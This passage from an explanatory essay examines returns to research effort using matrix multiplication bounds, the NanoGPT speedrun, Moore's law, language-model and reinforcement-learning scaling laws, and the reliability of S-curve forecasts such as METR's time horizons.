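OpenAI's bounds of September and October 2026 came from a collection of machine-generated mathematics. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, traces the main advance to an obstacle known since the 1980s. Strassen's starting computation contains two products that share their outputs, but an index that numbers rows in one product numbers columns in the other, so the products don't combine into one larger matrix product. The laser method avoids this problem by separating the products, which weakens the resulting bound.

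The cost is visible in two inequalities. If the pieces could fit together, the factor 4 in Strassen's inequality would become 2^ω:

- with the pieces separated, 4 × q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³
- with the pieces joined, 2^ω × q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³

Since ω ≥ 2, we have 2^ω ≥ 4, so joining the pieces never gives a worse bound. With q = 3, the second inequality becomes 6^ω ≤ 64, so ω < 2.322.

The OpenAI preprints get the same benefit as joining the pieces by adding a computation whose share of the total work becomes negligible as the number of copies grows. The obvious argument for joining the pieces is wrong. Li calls the general form of the preprints' method the untwisting lemma. Applying it once to Strassen's starting computation, available since 1986, gives a bound of 2.322, which is lower than any from more than three decades of work on the Coppersmith–Winograd identity.

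One preprint applied the idea to the Coppersmith–Winograd identity with q = 1, the version that had performed worst under the old analysis, and reached ω ≤ 2.258. This is below the 2.3078 limit for q = 5 but above both the 2.2387 limit for q = 1 and Alman's 2.16805. The next preprint started from polynomial multiplication. Multiplying two polynomials with a and b coefficients takes only a + b − 1 multiplications, rather than the ab of the direct method, because a + b − 1 values determine the product. With three coefficients each, that is 5 multiplications instead of 9. This gave ω ≤ 9/4.

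Mathematicians outside OpenAI soon reproduced the bound. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm, whereas OpenAI's proof had shown only that one exists. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extends the result to every number system in which division works and proves that no permitted combination of the proof's ingredients can give a bound below 9/4. It appeared 20 days after the date on OpenAI's preprint, so this direction reached its limit almost as soon as it became public.

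On 24 November 2026 OpenAI made the stronger claim that no algorithm can beat 9/4. If this is true, ω is exactly 2.25, and the common conjecture that it equals 2 is false. OpenAI says it has formalised the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reported six days later that nobody had yet announced an independent run of that check or a public assessment by a specialist. The formal version leaves out algorithms that use division, though this probably makes little difference to the exponent.

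The claim affects how much of the possible progress researchers had made by 1990. They had covered 62% of the distance from 3 to 2, or 83% of that from 3 to 9/4. Maier suggests that a true value above 2 would explain why progress stalled near 2.37. It could explain only part of the stall, because the records stopped about 0.12 above 9/4 and a new idea then covered that distance within weeks.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

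The speedrun began with a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. According to the public log, of which Ecosyste.ms keeps a copy, contributors compete to train a model with 124 million active parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text in the shortest time, using eight Nvidia H100 processors. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

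The table lists selected records. Savings are relative to the record immediately before, which isn't always shown. The last row combines several records.

| Date | Time (minutes) | Main idea | Minutes saved | Saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's program | | |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate; rotary encoding of word positions | 13.6 | 30 |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new rule for updating the model's weights | 6.5 | 21 |
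| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Several changes to the network's design | 7.1 | 32 |
| 6 November 2024 | 8.2 | Extra shortcuts between layers | 2.6 | 24 |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | Longer texts with a more efficient form of attention | 2.2 | 30 |
| 24 November 2024 | 4.66 | Attention span that grows during training | 0.4 | 7 |
| 13 January 2025 | 3.14 | 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer | 0.3 | 8 |
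| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 | Mixture of long and short attention spans | 0.15 | 5 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.33 | Many smaller changes | 0.7 | 22 |

The minutes saved by each improvement had to shrink, because the 13.6 minutes saved in June 2024 were more than four times the running time left in January 2025. The percentage of running time saved is a fairer measure, and it stayed high for much longer. The November 2024 switch to a more efficient form of attention saved less than a sixth as many minutes as the first improvement, but almost exactly the same share of the running time it started from.

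The time saved per record shrank first in absolute terms and later in percentage terms. The first 11 improvements, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 5.03, saved an average of 18% each. The next eight, which cut it to 2.99, saved about 6% each.

Part of this decline may come from how contributors group changes into submissions. The record of 14 October 2024 combined several design changes that someone else might have submitted one by one. As large gains became rare, a small gain was more likely to be worth submitting alone.

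The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025. Contributors had already applied the long list of optimisations described in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, but the time still fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months. This 22% saving clearly ended the plateau, and was similar to what a single good idea had achieved in 2024. *NanoGPT Speedrun*, a page marked as AI-generated, lists a later record below 90 seconds, but the page is too weak a source for extending the series.

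The company Prime Intellect had AI agents work on the speedrun, released the logs of about 10,000 runs and claimed that the agents had set a record. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to find new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Agents based on Anthropic's Opus repeatedly stopped working, while those based on OpenAI's Codex kept going but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

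This evidence covers only one set of agents, and OpenAI's matrix multiplication proofs suggest that AI systems can supply a new method in a different field. But the division of labour in the speedrun still affects how to read its curve. Automated tuning that takes little effort could produce a run of small records after new ideas had become rarer, making a direction look more promising than it is.

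*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce 19 steps in the log. An agent receives the program behind one record and, in some versions, a hint about the change that led to the next record. Each speedrun record modifies a known program, whereas the record-draw model assumes independent attempts. A useful change can make later ones easier or harder, and some savings overlap.

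### Moore's law with the researchers counted

Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) asked how many researchers it took to maintain that rate of growth.

They added up research spending by chip companies and their equipment suppliers, then divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. This number rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They defined research productivity as

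research productivity = growth rate of chip density / effective number of researchers

The growth rate stayed at about 35% a year, so productivity fell to about one-eighteenth of its original level, or by nearly 7% a year. The steady curve over time did not show this fall in the return on effort.

The decline was gradual relative to the progress made. Growth of 35% a year for 43 years multiplies density by about 400,000. An 18-fold increase in researchers, spread evenly over that rise, works out to about 70% more for each tenfold gain in density. A company could keep up the pace for a long time if its sales grew fast enough to pay for the additional researchers.

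The main objection is that Bloom and colleagues count every doubling of transistors per chip as the same amount of research output, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 counts as much as going from 1 billion to 2 billion. If output were instead the number of transistors added to a chip each year, it would have risen about 400,000-fold, and output per researcher more than 20,000-fold. The same history would then show large increasing returns. The choice of measure may partly explain why Christensen's chart of disk drive density, which showed increasing returns to engineering effort, differs from the Moore's law result.

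Bloom and colleagues reasonably use percentages, because standard theories of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers produces a constant percentage improvement each year. Their calculation shows that this assumption fails for chips. It doesn't show that the later doublings were worth less to users, or that chip research was a poor investment. Spending on chip research also paid for other improvements, such as lower power use, so the cost of improving density alone may have risen by less than the headline figure.

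The same choice arises in the speedrun. Cutting the time from 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds saves 40 seconds for someone who trains the model once. For someone with a fixed budget of processor time, it allows nearly 30% more training runs, and the same proportional cut to a three-day run would allow the same increase. Whether the extra runs justify another month of a programmer's time also depends on how many attempts the next saving takes, which the public log doesn't record.

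## Scaling experiments: what each tenfold increase buys

A record series shows when results improved but seldom what resources the improvement required. Between AlexNet and the last ImageNet winner, the networks, the hardware and the number of competing entries all changed. In a scaling experiment, researchers keep the method fixed, train many models with different amounts of data, compute or parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and score them all on the same test. Apart from random noise, any change in the score then comes from the quantity they varied. The data also include poor results, which a record series leaves out.

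A scaling experiment measures how much one method improves with more compute or data. A laboratory choosing between research directions also wants to know how much adding researchers would help. A flat scaling curve is a good reason to stop buying hardware for a method, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody will find a better one.

### A power law with a floor

Experiments on language models usually measure loss, as the NanoGPT speedrun does. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A common formula for how loss falls with compute is

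L = E + A·C^(−a)

Here C is compute and E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute goes in, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the reducible loss, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks. With a = 0.05:

| Compute, relative to the start | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss left (%) | 100 | 89 | 79 | 71 | 50 |

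Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining reducible loss. Halving that loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or just over a million, times as much compute.

The gain from one more unit of compute is aA·C^(−a−1), which falls to about an eleventh with every tenfold increase in compute. This gain shrinks from the first unit onwards, so the curve, like the one in the aircraft assembly example, has no inflection point on ordinary axes. A power law also looks the same at every scale. A chart of the reducible loss that ends at a thousand units of compute has exactly the same shape as one that ends at a million, once the axes are stretched to fit. Both curves appear to drop steeply and then level off, so a viewer at any date could conclude that rapid progress has just ended.

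### Three regions of a learning curve

The Chinese company Baidu ran the first large set of such experiments. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on subsets of a dataset, each roughly twice the size of the last, and for each subset searched for the network size that gave the lowest error. The work took about 50 years of processor time. The last two columns below follow from the paper's exponents.

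| Task | Exponent | Error removed by ten times the data (%) | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 0.066 | 14 | 39,000-fold |
| Predicting characters | 0.094 | 19 | 1,600-fold |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26 | 225-fold |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50 | 10-fold |
| ImageNet, one guess | 0.309 | 51 | 9-fold |
| ImageNet, five guesses | 0.488 | 67 | 4-fold |

The first two rows measure loss and the others measure error rates, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. But the return on data also differs greatly between the two ImageNet rows, which come from the same experiment. Even for a fixed method, the rate of return depends on the scoring rule.

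Hestness and colleagues divide the learning curve into three regions. In the first, the network has so little data that it can only guess. Their ImageNet networks did hardly better than chance with fewer than about 25 photographs per class. In the second, error falls as a power law as the data grows. In the third, error stops falling because the remaining mistakes come from wrong labels or from inputs that don't contain enough information to determine the answer. On logarithmic axes, the curve is flat, then falls in a straight line, then flattens again, forming an upside-down S. The team observed the third region only on toy problems, so the complete S for real tasks was what they expected rather than what they had measured.

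Several flat stretches in their data occurred because networks were too small or poorly configured. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters ran out of capacity and stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million did so after about 860 hours. Networks with 87 million parameters stayed close to the trend for longer. Poorly chosen training settings could also leave a network performing no better than guessing when it already had enough data to learn, which looks like the slow start of an S-curve.

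Better designs lowered the error without changing the exponent. Two different kinds of network for predicting words had almost the same exponent. For characters, a better training algorithm called Adam cut the loss by about 5% at every data size. At the exponent for character models, a 5% cut has the same effect as using about 1.7 times as much data, but the next tenfold increase still removes the same share of the loss. If all research worked like this, each new idea would lower the loss once without changing how quickly it falls with scale. Hestness and colleagues tested only a handful of designs, though, and left open whether some other change could steepen the curve.

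### Kaplan, Chinchilla and a corrected floor

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University extended the approach to transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the width or depth of the network made little difference within a wide range. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the exponents as 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5% and doubling the data lowers it by about 6%. These exponents are close to those Hestness and colleagues had measured on older kinds of network.

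Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. They had trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the earlier Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it did better on a large range of tasks. Developers had therefore been measuring the returns to compute on models with too many parameters and too little data, and some of the compute that progress seemed to require was unnecessary.

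The same team fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this fit. They recovered the losses of 240 models from the colours of the dots in a published chart. The original estimates did not fit these points well, and the reported confidence interval was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One of Hoffmann's co-authors later confirmed that these problems arose because the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding in the published figures made the errors worse.

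| | Original fit | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for parameters (α) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data (β) | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Reducible loss at Chinchilla's size | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Total loss at Chinchilla's size | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The last two rows apply each formula to 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The total losses differ by less than 3%, but the loss above the floor is 45% larger under the original fit. A small error in the floor causes a large error in the estimated room for improvement, and this happened despite hundreds of controlled runs. The re-estimate implied about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio Chinchilla had used, while the faulty fit implied about 70.

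Including the floor also makes the returns look flatter. Under the re-estimate, ten times Chinchilla's compute, allocated optimally, would remove 34% of the reducible loss, which is only 2.7% of the total loss. Without subtracting the floor, the calculated exponent would be about 0.01 instead of 0.18. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) describes the same effect in a simpler setting, where the exponents were smaller when the irreducible error was included.

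Recent papers have not changed the main findings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the analysis with various changes to the method and data, and the advice to balance model size and training data still held. The paper also reviews attempts to explain why Kaplan and colleagues reached a different answer. One possible reason is that they left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, when they counted a model's size. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still an open question why loss should follow a power law at all.

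Scaling formulas are less reliable for extrapolation than their close fits suggest. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas on a large collection of training runs. The Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation, but its error on the paper's measure rose from 0.77 for runs inside the fitted range to 2.46 for runs far outside it. The paper's own formula roughly halved the error inside the range but did almost as badly far outside it, at 2.32. When the formulas were fitted to a restricted selection of runs, the new one was clearly better far outside the range, with an error of 1.57 against 9.82 for the Chinchilla formula.

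### Sigmoids for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. For a math problem, the model writes several answers, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes answers like the right ones more likely. Researchers usually measure progress by the pass rate, which can't exceed 100%, so an S-shaped curve is a more natural choice than a power law.

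The largest published study of these curves is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and several universities. The team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. They fitted the formula

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) × 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

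R_0 is the pass rate at the start, and R_C is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training. A is now the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. This is the logistic curve with the logarithm of compute in place of time.

The position of the bend therefore depends on whether the compute axis is logarithmic or linear. In the team's longest run on the 8-billion-parameter model, C_mid was 10,909 GPU-hours and B was 1.70. The inflection point is at C_mid on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it is at C_mid × ((B − 1)/(B + 1))^(1/B), or about 4,900 GPU-hours. After that point, each extra hour raised the pass rate by less than the one before. The slow start is also less firmly established than the formula suggests, because the team left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fits, and pass rates in these experiments generally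 rose quickly and almost in a straight line during that period.

The formula separates two kinds of improvement that a single early comparison would confuse. The last column below follows from the fitted values.

| Training run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A | Share of total gain after 8,000 GPU-hours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 90 |
| Longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 34 |
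| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 37 |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 74 |

Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens made the model learn more slowly but raised its ceiling. After 8,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe was well ahead but had nearly stopped improving, much like direction A in the opening example, while the run with longer answers had made only a third of its eventual gain. Other changes mainly affected speed. Generating new answers while training continued kept the processors busy and brought the model to a similar ceiling with much less compute.

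Whether a change raises the ceiling can depend on the rest of the recipe. When the team added more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer to an early version, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. When they removed it from the finished recipe, the ceiling changed by no more than the margin of error, about 0.02. Some other part of the recipe had presumably made the extra precision unnecessary for that model, although it still helped the larger one. A single test could therefore have made the change look essential or useless, depending on the version of the recipe.

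### How far the early fits reached

Khatri and colleagues tested their curves by fitting them to the first part of a run, then continuing the run and comparing the results. On the longest run, a curve fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For the larger model, they fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked up to 45,000. Most comparisons between recipes used the first 8,000 GPU-hours to predict results at 16,000.

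These extrapolations cover large increases in compute but small increases in pass rate. According to the fitted curve, the longest run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The pass rate can't have risen by more than about 3 percentage points in between, so a forecast of no change would also have been nearly right. The other fits used data only up to the point where the models had made about 90% of their gain. The tests show that the curve is smooth near the top and that the recipe remains stable, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the ceiling from the steep part of the curve.

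The predicted ceiling depended on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the same run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered it to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 from both starting points, close to where the run levelled off. The comparison slightly favours the sigmoid because the team searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80 when fitting it, but 0.645 is well inside those limits. The two formulas become almost identical at high compute, and the power law gave the right ceiling once the team fitted it to late data alone.

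Neither formula allows for a collapse. A widely used recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers ran past the length limit and were cut off. The team found that training usually broke down once 10 to 15% of answers were being cut off, a warning sign that wasn't visible in the pass rates alone. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, a December 2025 study, likewise found that sigmoids described most runs but not the unstable ones. For those, it used the best score before the collapse as the ceiling.

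The ceilings also depend on the test problems. Khatri and colleagues' held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, the model stopped improving on outside benchmarks while it was still improving on the held-out problems. The ceiling of A = 0.61 therefore applies only to that model, recipe and set of problems, and doesn't show how far reinforcement learning can go.

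### Later tests of the sigmoid

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted the same formula to training in which a model generates its own practice problems. Leaving out the last 30% of the data lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6%. The paper measured the cumulative solve rate, which can't fall and so gives a smoother curve than an ordinary pass rate. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derived a saturating curve from a simplified model of a common training algorithm. The curve accounted for at least 91% of the variation in rewards across three models.

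Two other studies are less encouraging about estimating the ceiling. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained language models of up to a billion parameters to play chess, first on human games and then by reinforcement learning on puzzles. They concluded that a ceiling can't be estimated reliably unless a run is long enough to reach it. Most of their runs were too short, so they used a straight line in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both shapes against later training results and found that the reliability of the shapes varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

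The fitted values from Khatri and colleagues' longest run show why a straight line and a sigmoid are hard to tell apart over a limited range. The line below passes through the sigmoid at 5,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (% of total gain) | 21 | 46 | 74 | 90 | 97 |
| Straight line (% of total gain) | 21 | 47 | 74 | 100 | 126 |

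The sigmoid and the straight line differ by at most 2 points between 5,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours, but by 10 points at 40,000 and almost 30 at 80,000. They also diverge at 2,500 GPU-hours, where the sigmoid gives 8% and the straight line is already below zero. A straight line can still hold over a long range if the measure has no maximum. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used an Elo rating, as in chess, and found that it rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. This trend allowed reliable extrapolation over as much as a hundredfold increase in compute.

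Shen and colleagues' experiment also shows that the ceiling for one input depends on how much of another is used. Models that had trained on more human games started reinforcement learning at a higher level and gained more from each tenfold increase in it. With small budgets, it was best to use nearly all the training on human games. As the budget grew, returns from human games fell and reinforcement learning became relatively more useful, so its best share rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A laboratory that saw only the flattening returns from human games could have missed the growing value of reinforcement learning.

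The results of Cheng and colleagues suggest one reason for the ceilings. They compared the strategies a model used before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. If training mostly selects among strategies the model already has, gains should run out once the model nearly always picks a good one. Selection can't be the whole explanation, since 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the 16 earlier answers to the same question. But some of those strategies may have been present before training and too rare to show up in so small a sample.

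### Small gains per step and long tasks

All these curves measure loss or correct answers, and users may care about something else. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that shrinking gains on short tasks can hide large gains on long ones. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the system gets each step right with probability p regardless of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives

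H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Step accuracy | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed with 50% success | 7 | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |
| Steps completed with 99% success | under 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% adds nine points, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one, but each increase lets the system complete tasks about ten times as long. By then, the system would score near the maximum on a benchmark of single steps. The steady doubling of time horizons measured by the research organisation METR would require the error rate per step to halve in each doubling period, which looks like a slowdown on a chart of accuracy.

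The argument changes the value of a gain in step accuracy, but not the compute needed to achieve it. The length of task a system can complete is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step. If that error rate followed a power law with an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute would lengthen tasks by only 12%. With an exponent of 0.3, it would double them, and making tasks ten times as long would take about 2,200 times the compute. If one step in a thousand fails for reasons that compute can't fix, such as a faulty tool, the task length at 50% success never passes 693 steps. Someone who uses the system for one step at a time gains less than a percentage point in accuracy from the move to 99.9%.

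Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of words, each with a number attached, and in every turn the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But in half of its attempts, the best model in this test, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake before completing 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the attempts to contain a mistake, so the model's accuracy must have dropped as the task went on.

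To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell somewhat even when the history was entirely correct, which suggests that the length of the text itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were no less prone to this, though very large ones handled a long, correct history almost perfectly. Models trained to reason before answering showed no effect from earlier errors.

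If accuracy drops over a long history, even one without errors, the system can complete only shorter tasks. A tendency to repeat mistakes doesn't affect the measured task length, because the team stops counting at the first mistake. That tendency does matter in real work, where a system might otherwise notice an error and repair it. A system that reliably corrects itself could complete far longer tasks than its step accuracy implies.

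Independence can also fail because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a system gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, so the formula gives about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. The true chance is about 62%, and it stays above 50% however long the task is. The formula can also overestimate the chance of success. If every long task includes one kind of step that the system always gets wrong, the system completes none of them, even with an average step accuracy of 99.9%.

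When the team asked 2025 models to do the whole sum in one turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% success, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula, these lengths correspond to step accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%, differences that are almost invisible in single steps. The task is artificial, and the team says that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. In the experiment with separate turns, larger models kept going for longer, with no sign of diminishing returns. But the team had at most four model sizes from any one family and chose not to fit a scaling law, so its results don't show how many more steps a model ten times larger would complete.

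## Can the bend be located from the data so far?

The bend usually can't be located until the curve has passed it. Sandberg and colleagues found that sigmoids often fit past data very well but tend to predict the future badly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. A laboratory deciding whether to keep funding a direction needs an answer sooner. If it can't get one from the direction's own data, it has to rely on how similar directions progressed, or fund another year of work and see what happens.

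### Why early data leave the ceiling open

Dividing the logistic equation by y gives the relative growth rate, y'/y = k(1 − y/L). The ceiling L affects growth only through the fraction y/L, which is close to zero at the start. The table shows the relative growth of two curves with the same k but different ceilings.

| Level reached | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 10 | 0.90k | 0.80k | 0.70k | 0.50k | 0.20k |
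| Ceiling of 20 | 0.95k | 0.90k | 0.85k | 0.75k | 0.60k |

At a level of 1, the two rates differ by only about 5%. At 5, the lower curve's inflection point, the larger rate is 1.5 times the smaller, and at 8 it is three times the smaller.

Noise easily hides a 5% difference. Suppose each measurement has a standard error of 10%, and the level grows about 2.7-fold between one measurement and the next. The growth rate calculated from two such measurements has an error of about 14%, nearly three times the difference between the curves. A forecaster would need about 30 independent pairs of measurements at that level to tell the curves apart with reasonable confidence. In practice k is unknown too, and a slightly higher k with a ceiling of 10 gives the same growth at a level of 1 as a lower k with a ceiling of 20. The forecaster then has to detect a change in the growth rate, which is even smaller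 than the 5% difference.

Statisticians call a model structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine its parameters uniquely, and practically identifiable if the data someone actually has are good enough to estimate them. The logistic curve is structurally identifiable, because noise-free points from any part of it determine the ceiling, but it is often not practically identifiable. Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, generated artificial data from several growth models and varied the number and timing of the observations. When the observations covered only the early and middle part of logistic growth, the range of plausible ceilings was extremely wide. They suggest collecting more observations, reducing noise, or using knowledge from outside the data.

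Even noise-free data wouldn't be enough to locate the bend if the true curve were not exactly logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give a family of curves that are identical up to half the ceiling and then diverge. For a simple example, suppose growth follows y' = k(1 − y/100)y up to a level of 50, where the term in brackets has fallen to 0.5. Above 50, that term could keep falling at the same pace and reach zero at 100, fall faster and reach zero at 70, or fall more slowly and reach zero at 200. All three curves are S-shaped, and they coincide up to 50. If the ceiling is 200, growth peaks at a level of 100, so an analyst who saw growth level off at 50 and called that the inflection point would have placed it at half its true level.

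Sandberg and colleagues also fitted sigmoids to a simulated outbreak at successive dates, and the fitted inflection point tended to fall near the date of the forecast. This is probably because a much earlier bend would already be clear in the data, and a much later one would not yet be visible. If the last few points happen to be slightly low, the sigmoid can fit them only by bending near the end of the data.

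This suggests an easy check for any claim that a curve has just turned. The analyst removes the last year of data, refits the curve, and repeats. If the estimated bend moves earlier with each cut, it reflects the date of the analysis rather than the process.

### How far off the fitted ceiling tends to be

Alain Debecker and the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted S-curves to simulated data some 35,000 times and tabulated the likely error in the ceiling, given the noise in each data point and the share of the curve that the data cover. Modis (1994) reports the results in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the same error with 95%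 confidence.

Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, applied the tables to energy data that end in 2017 or early 2018:

| Series | Share of fitted curve covered (%) | Error in ceiling (%) | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from fracking | 30 | ±30 | 95 |
| World energy use | 70 | ±14 | 90 |
| US oil from conventional wells | 85 | ±2.8 | 95 |

These errors look much smaller than the argument about early data suggests, especially the one for fracking. One reason is that the simulated data came from a logistic curve, so the tables include the effect of noise but not the chance that the formula is wrong. Another is that Modis fitted cumulative output for both oil series. Each cumulative total contains all the earlier ones, so the totals are smooth and follow a fitted curve closely even when the yearly figures don't.

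The share of the curve covered also depends on the ceiling, which is what the forecaster is trying to estimate. Suppose the true ceiling is 100 and the data stop at 50. If the fit puts the ceiling at 70, the forecaster will believe the data cover 71% of the curve and look up an error of about 14%. The resulting range of 60 to 80 excludes the true ceiling. A forecaster who underestimates the ceiling will therefore also be too confident in that estimate.

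Forecasts from fitted S-curves are more likely to be too low than too high. Modis, a contributor to the survey *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), writes that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. He makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, provided he can justify it. This counters the bias, but the size of the correction depends on the forecaster's judgement. Modis's own forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, though he notes that this was within the expected error.

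The fracking forecast has done worse so far. Modis expected total US oil production to fall to 2,900 million barrels in 2025, or about 8 million a day, as fracking passed its peak. The U.S. Energy Information Administration has since reported more than 13 million barrels a day. The 30% error range applies to the total oil that fracking will ever produce, and that total may still fall within it. But the forecast got the timing of the decline badly wrong, which would have mattered to a company deciding whether to drill in 2025.

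Forecasters also have to decide which quantity to fit. Modis shows that an S-curve fitted to Microsoft's quarterly revenue gives a very different forecast from one fitted to its cumulative revenue. Fitting cumulative revenue treats the company as a product whose sales will end, while fitting quarterly revenue assumes that the company will last. Similarly, an analyst of a research direction could fit the best score at each date or the total number of improvements so far, and would first have to decide whether the direction will stay useful permanently or eventually be finished.

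### A bend in METR's time horizons

METR's series of time horizons became a prominent test of these methods. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, tests AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve to each system's results:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The original study used about 170 tasks, from software actions that take seconds to research problems that take about eight hours. It found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons had an R² of 0.98.

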